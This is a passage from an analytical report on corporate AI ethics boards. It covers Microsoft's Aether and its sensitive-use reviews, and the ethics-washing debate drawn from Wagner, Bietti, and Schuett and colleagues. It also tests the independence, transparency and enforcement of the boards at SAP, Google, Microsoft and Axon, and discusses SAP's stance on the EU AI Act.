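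Microsoft writes that the working group "took separate decisions", although it describes the group's job as giving insight and recommendations. Most likely, nobody overruled the group, so its advice had the same effect as a decision.

The case is a good example of what an internal board can do. The group had enough technical knowledge to distinguish a riskier use from two others, and it gave its advice before Microsoft had built anything. But Microsoft chose this case to teach other organisations about its governance, and was unlikely to choose one in which executives ignored Aether's advice. There is no customer account to compare with Microsoft's. On his website, Horvitz mentions other customer projects that Microsoft declined or limited after a review, but gives no details.

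### What is left for Aether?

The training material has no date and may describe an arrangement that Microsoft has since changed. According to Horvitz's website, the review of sensitive uses moved from Aether to the Office of Responsible AI after 2019. In Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025), a Sensitive Uses and Emerging Technologies team does the reviews with help from a panel of experts from across the company. The reviews result in "requirements" that often go beyond the Responsible AI Standard, so the process seems to have become more binding as Aether's role in it shrank.

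Aether now mainly advises on new technology. It organises "Laser studies", in which a group of experts spends weeks or months examining a potentially disruptive technology. Such groups studied GPT-4 and the programming assistant GitHub Copilot, and gave the product teams guidance months before release. An earlier project, begun in 2019, worked on ways to certify where a photo or video comes from. It led to a collaboration with the BBC, the Canadian broadcaster CBC and *The New York Times*, and later to an industry standard for labelling the origin of media.

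In 2025 Microsoft still listed Aether among the teams with "critical functions" in managing AI risks. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* does not appear to mention Aether, though it covers the company's governance in detail. Aether is evidently no longer central to how the company presents its oversight of AI, but the omission doesn't mean that Microsoft has closed the committee.

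The executive-level body that Microsoft describes is the Responsible AI Council, which Smith leads with Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer. It meets every quarter, and its members are corporate vice presidents from engineering, sales and the other parts of the business. Its membership resembles that of SAP's steering committee more closely than Aether's does.

Microsoft has processed more than 1,900 sensitive-use submissions since 2019, according to the 2026 report. More than 450 of them, nearly a quarter, came between July 2025 and June 2026. Over 30 per cent of these recent cases involved AI agents or similar systems that act with some autonomy, and nearly 30 per cent were systems built for particular customers. SAP has not published such figures for its own committee.

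Microsoft doesn't report how many cases it refused or sent back for changes. The 2025 and 2026 reports describe four sensitive-use reviews at length, and all four products reached users. One was Smart Impression, which drafts the summary of a radiologist's report. The reviewers were concerned that the software would include findings the radiologist had never made. To meet their requirements, the team left the feature off by default and blocked drafts from entering a patient's record until a radiologist had reviewed and approved them. This is reasonable evidence that reviews change products, but it doesn't help estimate how often they stop one.

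### The layoff of 2023

Microsoft also had a separate ethics and society team inside its AI organisation. In March 2023, Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* reported that the company had laid off the whole team as part of cuts that affected 10,000 employees. Current and former employees told the newsletter that Microsoft no longer had a dedicated team to make sure its principles shaped product design. Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI.

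*AI Ethics Team Gutted at Microsoft* (Mackie, 2023) summarises Platformer's findings that the team had about 30 engineers, designers and philosophers in 2020, and that Microsoft then dispersed them across the company. Platformer attributed the team's end largely to pressure from Scott and the chief executive, Satya Nadella, to get OpenAI's models to customers faster. If that is right, Scott, one of the two leaders of the Responsible AI Council, had earlier pushed for speed at the expense of an ethics team.

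International Business Times' *Microsoft Axes AI Ethics And Society Team As Part Of Mass Layoffs* quotes Microsoft's reply that over six years it had "increased the number of people across our product teams" and in the Office of Responsible AI who were accountable for its principles. Microsoft also praised the Ethics and Society team's "trailblazing work".

The reply is relevant but does not fully answer the employees. Moving ethics work into product teams can be sensible because people there know the software best, but those doing the work may answer to managers whose main job is to release the product. Aether could not make up for the loss because a committee that advises on difficult questions can't sit in on the daily design of hundreds of products.

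### The Israeli military contract

On 6 August 2025 *The Guardian*, working with +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store recordings of phone calls. The unit had reportedly collected them through mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank, and its informal motto was "a million calls an hour", according to the Israeli business newspaper Calcalist.

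Microsoft (2025) responded on 15 August that its standard terms of service prohibit such use. It hired the law firm Covington & Burling to review the allegations, with technical help from an independent consultancy. On 25 September, Smith told employees that the company had "ceased and disabled a set of services" to a unit of Israel's defence ministry (Smith, 2025). These included cloud storage and AI services. The review was still under way but had found evidence for parts of *The Guardian*'s report, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands.

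No source appears to show that Aether took part in the decision, before the contract or during the review. It is also unclear whether anyone submitted the unit's use of Azure as a sensitive use. Mass surveillance would clearly meet the human rights criterion, but an employee who sees an order for cloud storage may have no reason to think of it as AI, or may not know what the customer will store.

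Microsoft had limited ways to find out later. Its reviewers looked at the company's own contracts, accounts and correspondence, but not the unit's data. Smith thanked *The Guardian* because its sources had information "we could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments", as quoted in Windows Central's *Microsoft moves to block Israeli military from using some Azure cloud*. Those commitments protect customers for good reason, but they also mean an internal board may have to rely on journalists to learn how a customer uses a product.

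Microsoft's staff had objected too. A group called No Azure for Apartheid had disrupted company events in 2025, and Microsoft had fired five employees in connection with the protests. It is hard to tell how much the protests influenced the decision, since it came only after the press reports.

The withdrawal was also narrow. Microsoft continued to provide cybersecurity services to Israel, according to the technology news site GeekWire. *The Guardian*'s sources said that Unit 8200 had moved its data out of Azure in early August, weeks before the withdrawal, and planned to transfer it to Amazon's cloud.

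## Are these boards ethics washing, and how can one tell?

The term "ethics washing" was new when SAP launched its advisory panel in September 2018. In *Ethics as an escape from regulation* (2018), Ben Wagner traces it to a conference talk that the internet law scholar Chris Marsden gave that May.

### Wagner's argument

Wagner's starting point is that almost everyone agreed something had to be done about new technology, but few could say what. Ethics looked like a policy and required no legislation. Governments that were unable or unwilling to regulate could point to companies' ethical commitments, and companies could keep regulating themselves under the more appealing name of ethics.

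A framework that promises to go beyond the law can do harm by becoming an excuse for ignoring it. Wagner's example is Google DeepMind, an AI laboratory that had received the health data of 1.6 million people without a legal basis. At a conference, a member of its ethics team kept stressing how ethically the company behaved, and blamed the British government for the data sharing.

Governments can do something similar. In 2018 the European Commission planned to base AI ethics guidelines on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, and Wagner asked why it didn't simply call for those rights to apply to digital technology. People can claim rights in court, unlike ethical guidelines. He thought the Commission would make the guidelines binding only after frequent and well-publicised violations. The EU later passed a binding AI law, so the guidelines did not permanently replace regulation.

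Wagner takes the phrase "ethics shopping" from the European Group on Ethics, which advises the European Commission. He doesn't quite define it, but his examples suggest it means picking some values and leaving out others. The Group's principles included human dignity, added sustainability, and left out freedom of assembly and cultural rights. A company that writes its own principles can likewise choose the ones that restrict it least.

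He isn't against ethics as such. He believes that law and ethics can both improve technology, especially while engineers are still designing it, and he proposes six minimum criteria for an approach that deserves to be taken seriously:

- early and regular involvement of everyone with a stake in the technology
- independent oversight from outside, which need not be public
- transparent procedures that show the reasons for decisions
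- a stable list of standards, with a plausible justification for the choice of values
- no use of ethics as a substitute for fundamental or human rights
- a clear statement of how the commitments relate to the law, and what happens when the two conflict

Wagner doesn't discuss SAP or Axon. He mentions Microsoft only for a proposal on identifying the culprits behind cyberattacks. Google's ATEAC did not exist yet when he wrote.

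SAP does best on the last two criteria. Its policy commits it to human rights, and in version 3.0 SAP states that the policy does not override any law and that staff should report conflicts to the AI Ethics Office. SAP does badly on independent oversight, because no outsider is known to have the power to examine the steering committee's decisions. Stability is a problem for both SAP and Google, because SAP dropped its red line on environmental damage and Google dropped its pledge on weapons.

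None of the six criteria requires a company to follow its ethics board's advice. A company could meet them all, explain itself openly, and still sell a product its advisers opposed.

### Bietti's reply and other views

The legal scholar Elettra Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, agrees that technology companies use the language of ethics to support deregulation and self-regulation. But she objects to critics who go on to dismiss ethics itself, which she calls "ethics bashing". She argues that they confuse moral philosophy with particular structures such as ethics boards, or see it as a cover-up, a rival to political organising or an academic luxury. Bietti regards ethics as a way of examining any practice, which includes asking whether a company should have an ethics board at all.

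Bietti's reply answers Wagner only where he seems to treat ethics as the soft alternative to law. It does not refute his main point about regulation, because a company could employ excellent philosophers and still use their presence to argue against a law. Wagner had also conceded that his criticism does not do justice to people who think hard about ethical frameworks. The reply works better against Wagner's less careful followers. For example, the Axon board's objections to the Taser drone were good or bad arguments regardless of who had set up the board.

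Tafani, in *What's wrong with AI ethics narratives*, goes further than Wagner and describes work on algorithmic fairness as "a tool of distraction to avoid legal regulation". She argues that technology companies turn political problems that would be expensive to solve into technical ones. Her claim is too sweeping. Microsoft made a concrete decision about a customer when it refused to support face recognition at traffic stops, though the evidence for this comes from Microsoft.

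Edward Harcourt, interim director of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, argues in *Ethics-washing and Us-washing* (2026) that criticism of AI can also be an evasion when it obscures people's own responsibility for the values these systems embody. In SAP's case, some of that responsibility belongs to the employers who decide how to use a ranking of job applicants.

Recent research looks more closely at what happens inside companies. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026), a case study of OpenAI, describes ethics washing as ethics becoming "a reputational asset rather than a binding constraint", while release schedules and partnerships drive the real decisions. It also cites interviews in which the staff responsible for ethics treated it as a process to manage rather than a moral limit. SAP's forms and Microsoft's six-step review are therefore limited evidence of real constraint, since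 a company can complete every step and change very little. *Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (2026) treats the weakening of ethical authority under competitive pressure as a failure of governance, not just of internal management.

### What gives a board power?

*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) is a more practical guide. It is mainly for companies that build the most advanced AI, and it focuses on whether a board reduces risks to society.

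Schuett and colleagues' example of a powerful board is Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on what people may post on Facebook and Instagram. Meta pays into a trust several years in advance. The trust funds a separate company, which contracts with the board's members and has an annual budget of $20 million. Members serve three-year terms, renewable twice, and a committee of the board proposes new members. Meta has to follow the board's decisions on individual posts. In 2023 Schuett and colleagues knew of no other ethics board whose decisions were binding.

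Arrangements like these limit how a company can pressure its board. A company that picks every new member can gradually change the board's direction, and one that controls the budget can threaten to cut it. Schuett and colleagues also recommend that companies be unable to remove members over the substance of their decisions.

Even a binding decision has limits. If a company breaks its contract with an outside board, the worst legal consequence is having to pay. A board of employees can hardly bind the company at all. The authors expect few companies to accept a binding board, because it would reduce their power. An advisory board has to rely on other pressure, such as publishing its advice or threatening to resign. Employees and shareholders can add to that pressure.

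### Three tests

Based on these arguments, one could test a board for independence, transparency and enforcement. Independence depends on who appoints the members, who pays them and who can dissolve the board. Transparency depends on whether outsiders can read the board's advice and the company's response. Enforcement depends on whether the company must follow the advice or faces consequences for refusing.

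| | SAP's advisory panel | SAP's steering committee | ATEAC | Aether | Axon's board |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Independence:** who appoints the members? | SAP, by an unknown procedure | SAP | Google | Microsoft | Axon chose the first members; unknown for later ones |
| Who pays them? | Unknown | SAP, as employees | Nobody, according to Piper | Microsoft, as employees | Axon |
| Who can dissolve it? | Probably SAP | SAP | Google | Microsoft | Probably Axon |
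| **Transparency:** is its advice public? | Mostly not; SAP summarised the 2023 meeting | No | It never gave any | A few cases chosen by Microsoft | Yes, in the board's reports |
| Is the company's response public? | Only on staff training | No | Does not apply | In those few cases | In part |
| **Enforcement:** must the company follow its advice? | No | SAP must wait for a review of high-risk cases; a final veto is uncertain | No | No | No, but Axon had agreed to consult it |
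| Has refusing its advice cost the company anything? | Unknown | Unknown | Does not apply | Unknown | Yes, nine public resignations |

None of the five does well on independence, since each probably existed only as long as its company wanted it. Axon's board does best on the other two tests. But Axon paid each member $5,000 a year and another $5,000 for every meeting they attended, plus travel costs, according to Schuett and colleagues. With two official meetings a year, that comes to $15,000 a year before travel. The money might make a member hesitate to leave, but nine left anyway.

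The unknowns in SAP's columns don't prove that SAP is ethics washing. Confidentiality can let a company show advisers its unfinished products and let the advisers be blunt. But it also means that outsiders can't tell whether the company listens to its board.

The best evidence against a charge of ethics washing would be a decision that went against the company's commercial interest and that it would probably not have made without its board. Axon's 2019 promise to keep face recognition off its cameras is a good example, because the company publicly followed its board's advice and gave up a feature it could have sold. Microsoft's traffic-stop case is weaker evidence, since Microsoft chose which case to publish. Google's ATEAC closed too early to judge. SAP has published no comparable case, only a panel member's general remark that it pauses projects.

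### Outsiders or insiders?

Outside members have less to lose by objecting, but they know only what is public and what the company decides to show them. Schuett and colleagues point out that a company may, even unintentionally, leave out important facts, deliver them late or bury them in long documents.

Members of an internal board can ask colleagues questions, and they hear about products sooner than outsiders do, as Aether's experts did with GPT-4. But senior managers can dissolve the board at any time.

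The trade-off isn't absolute. Axon's outside board saw the first drone plan early enough to study and vote on it, but its access depended on Axon's goodwill.

Schuett and colleagues suggest that outside board members could get better information by attending the meetings of particular teams, building relationships with trusted employees, or acting as a contact point for whistleblowers. They also see a risk in adding another layer of review, because product teams may check their own work less carefully if they expect the board to catch mistakes. A part-time board may not have time to catch them.

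### SAP and the EU's AI rules

Wagner's theory suggests looking at how a company behaves towards the law as well as what it promises. SAP describes its AI principles as a commitment "to move beyond what is legally required". The introduction to version 3.0 of its policy also lists the commercial benefits of ethical AI, including customer trust, lower legal risk and a competitive advantage. These motives could make the policy vulnerable if ethics became unprofitable, though they don't make it a sham.

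The EU's AI Act became law in 2024 and takes effect in stages. Since February 2025 it has prohibited certain uses, such as social scoring and, with some exceptions, emotion recognition at work. Software that ranks job applicants is legal but counts as high-risk. Its makers have to manage risks throughout the product's life, examine their training data for bias, keep records and make human oversight possible. These duties were originally due to apply in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments, known as the AI Omnibus, that would postpone them for hiring software to December 2027 at the latest. SAP's deadline now depends on what the EU's negotiators agreed.

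SAP's claim to go beyond the law is only partly convincing. Its new red lines on social scoring and emotion recognition overlap with the EU AI Act's prohibitions, so they probably add most outside the EU, where SAP's policy applies and the Act generally does not. But SAP's handbook already required representative training data and human control of an applicant-ranking feature in 2023, before the Act existed. Once the Act's high-risk rules apply, outside authorities will be able to enforce similar duties with fines, which neither SAP's panel nor its committee can do.

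SAP's chief executive, Christian Klein, has asked for looser rules. In a July 2025 interview with the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung*, he and Roland Busch, the head of the engineering company Siemens, urged the EU to revise the AI Act and other overlapping rules, according to Business Today's *Siemens And SAP Chiefs Slam EU AI Laws For Hampering Innovation* (2025). The harshest words in the English-language reports came from Busch, who called the Act "one of the key reasons why Europe is falling behind" and the Data Act, a separate law on data use, "toxic" for digital business. According to Techzine's *CEOs of Siemens and SAP*, Klein warned against simply copying the American approach and said that a lack of infrastructure was not Europe's main problem. Both men wanted Europe to reform its data rules before investing in data centres.

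While the EU was negotiating the AI Omnibus, Klein later signed an open letter with the heads of six other companies, including Airbus and Siemens. They asked for a radical simplification of digital rules and an end to overlapping requirements for industrial AI, according to heise online's *Wake-up call from industry*. The TÜV Association, which represents German testing organisations, replied that separate rules for each sector would create a regulatory vacuum and a new patchwork. Its members earn money by testing products, so they have their own interest in the rules.

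SAP has thus praised its own ethics while lobbying for lighter regulation, the combination that worried Wagner. This is weak evidence of ethics washing, because no source shows SAP using its panel or committee to argue against the AI Act, and a company can accept a law's aims while objecting to duplicated paperwork. The evidence would be much stronger if SAP tried to remove a legal duty that it claims to fulfil voluntarily.

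### What do outside ratings measure?

SAP says in its training material that it was one of six companies to meet all the World Benchmarking Alliance's criteria for ethical AI in 2024, and that it won a Responsible AI Impact Award from SustainableIT.org in 2025. SAP doesn't explain what the award's judges examined.

The Alliance is a non-profit organisation that compares large companies on their contribution to the United Nations' development goals. World Benchmarking Alliance's *Methodology for the 2026 Digital Inclusion Benchmark* (2024) lists five things that a company can score for:

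- AI principles that apply to the whole group
- a commitment to follow regional or international AI frameworks
- respect for human rights in those principles
- human rights impact assessments of the AI it develops or uses
- disclosure of how it governs AI

Of the five equally weighted criteria in Wikirate's *DIB-D.02*, only the one on impact assessments covers what a company does to examine its AI. The other four cover what it has promised or published, so a company could score 80 per cent without ever assessing a system. The Alliance scores companies entirely from public information and gives zero for anything they don't disclose. This makes the rating easy to check, but readers can't tell from it whether SAP's committee ever stopped a product. The methodology dates from December 2024, so the criteria SAP met earlier that year may have been slightly different.

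The rating still gives customers some information, because most large technology companies did worse. World Benchmarking Alliance's *New data on ethical AI to ring in the Global Digital Compact* (September 2024) reports that 71 out of 200 had AI principles, 41 had internal governance structures such as an ethics committee, and 16 had conducted human rights impact assessments. These figures make SAP's claim to be one of six plausible, though the article doesn't name the six. The Alliance added that having a committee guarantees nothing, and that researchers still needed to separate effective structures from "those that exist only on paper".

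The World Benchmarking Alliance later reported in *Tech sector progress on AI accountability threatens to stall* that none of the major companies disclosed the results of their human rights impact assessments. It also found that none of 200 companies had provided evidence of comprehensive assessments covering the AI they develop, buy and use. That includes SAP, if it was still among the 200.

SAP's panel may also have a tie to the Alliance. In the 2023 interview in which Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem praised SAP's ethics structure, she compared it with other companies' based on "my experience at World Benchmark Alliance", as quoted by SAP. She said only 22 per cent of companies, including SAP, mentioned ethics on their websites. World Benchmarking Alliance's *2024 Investor statement on Ethical AI* (2024) reports that 44 of 200 companies, the same share, disclosed AI principles in 2023.

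Her role at the Alliance is unclear. The 2024 methodology names five expert reviewers, and neither she nor any other known member of SAP's panel is among them. Her biography in *Responsible by Design* (2025), a report by the Dutch think tank HCSS, mentions her advisory work for SAP but not the Alliance. SAP has also adopted the UNESCO principles she helped to draft, and the Alliance rewards this kind of commitment to an international framework. None of this shows that she influenced SAP's score, but SAP could settle the question by saying what she did for the Alliance and when.
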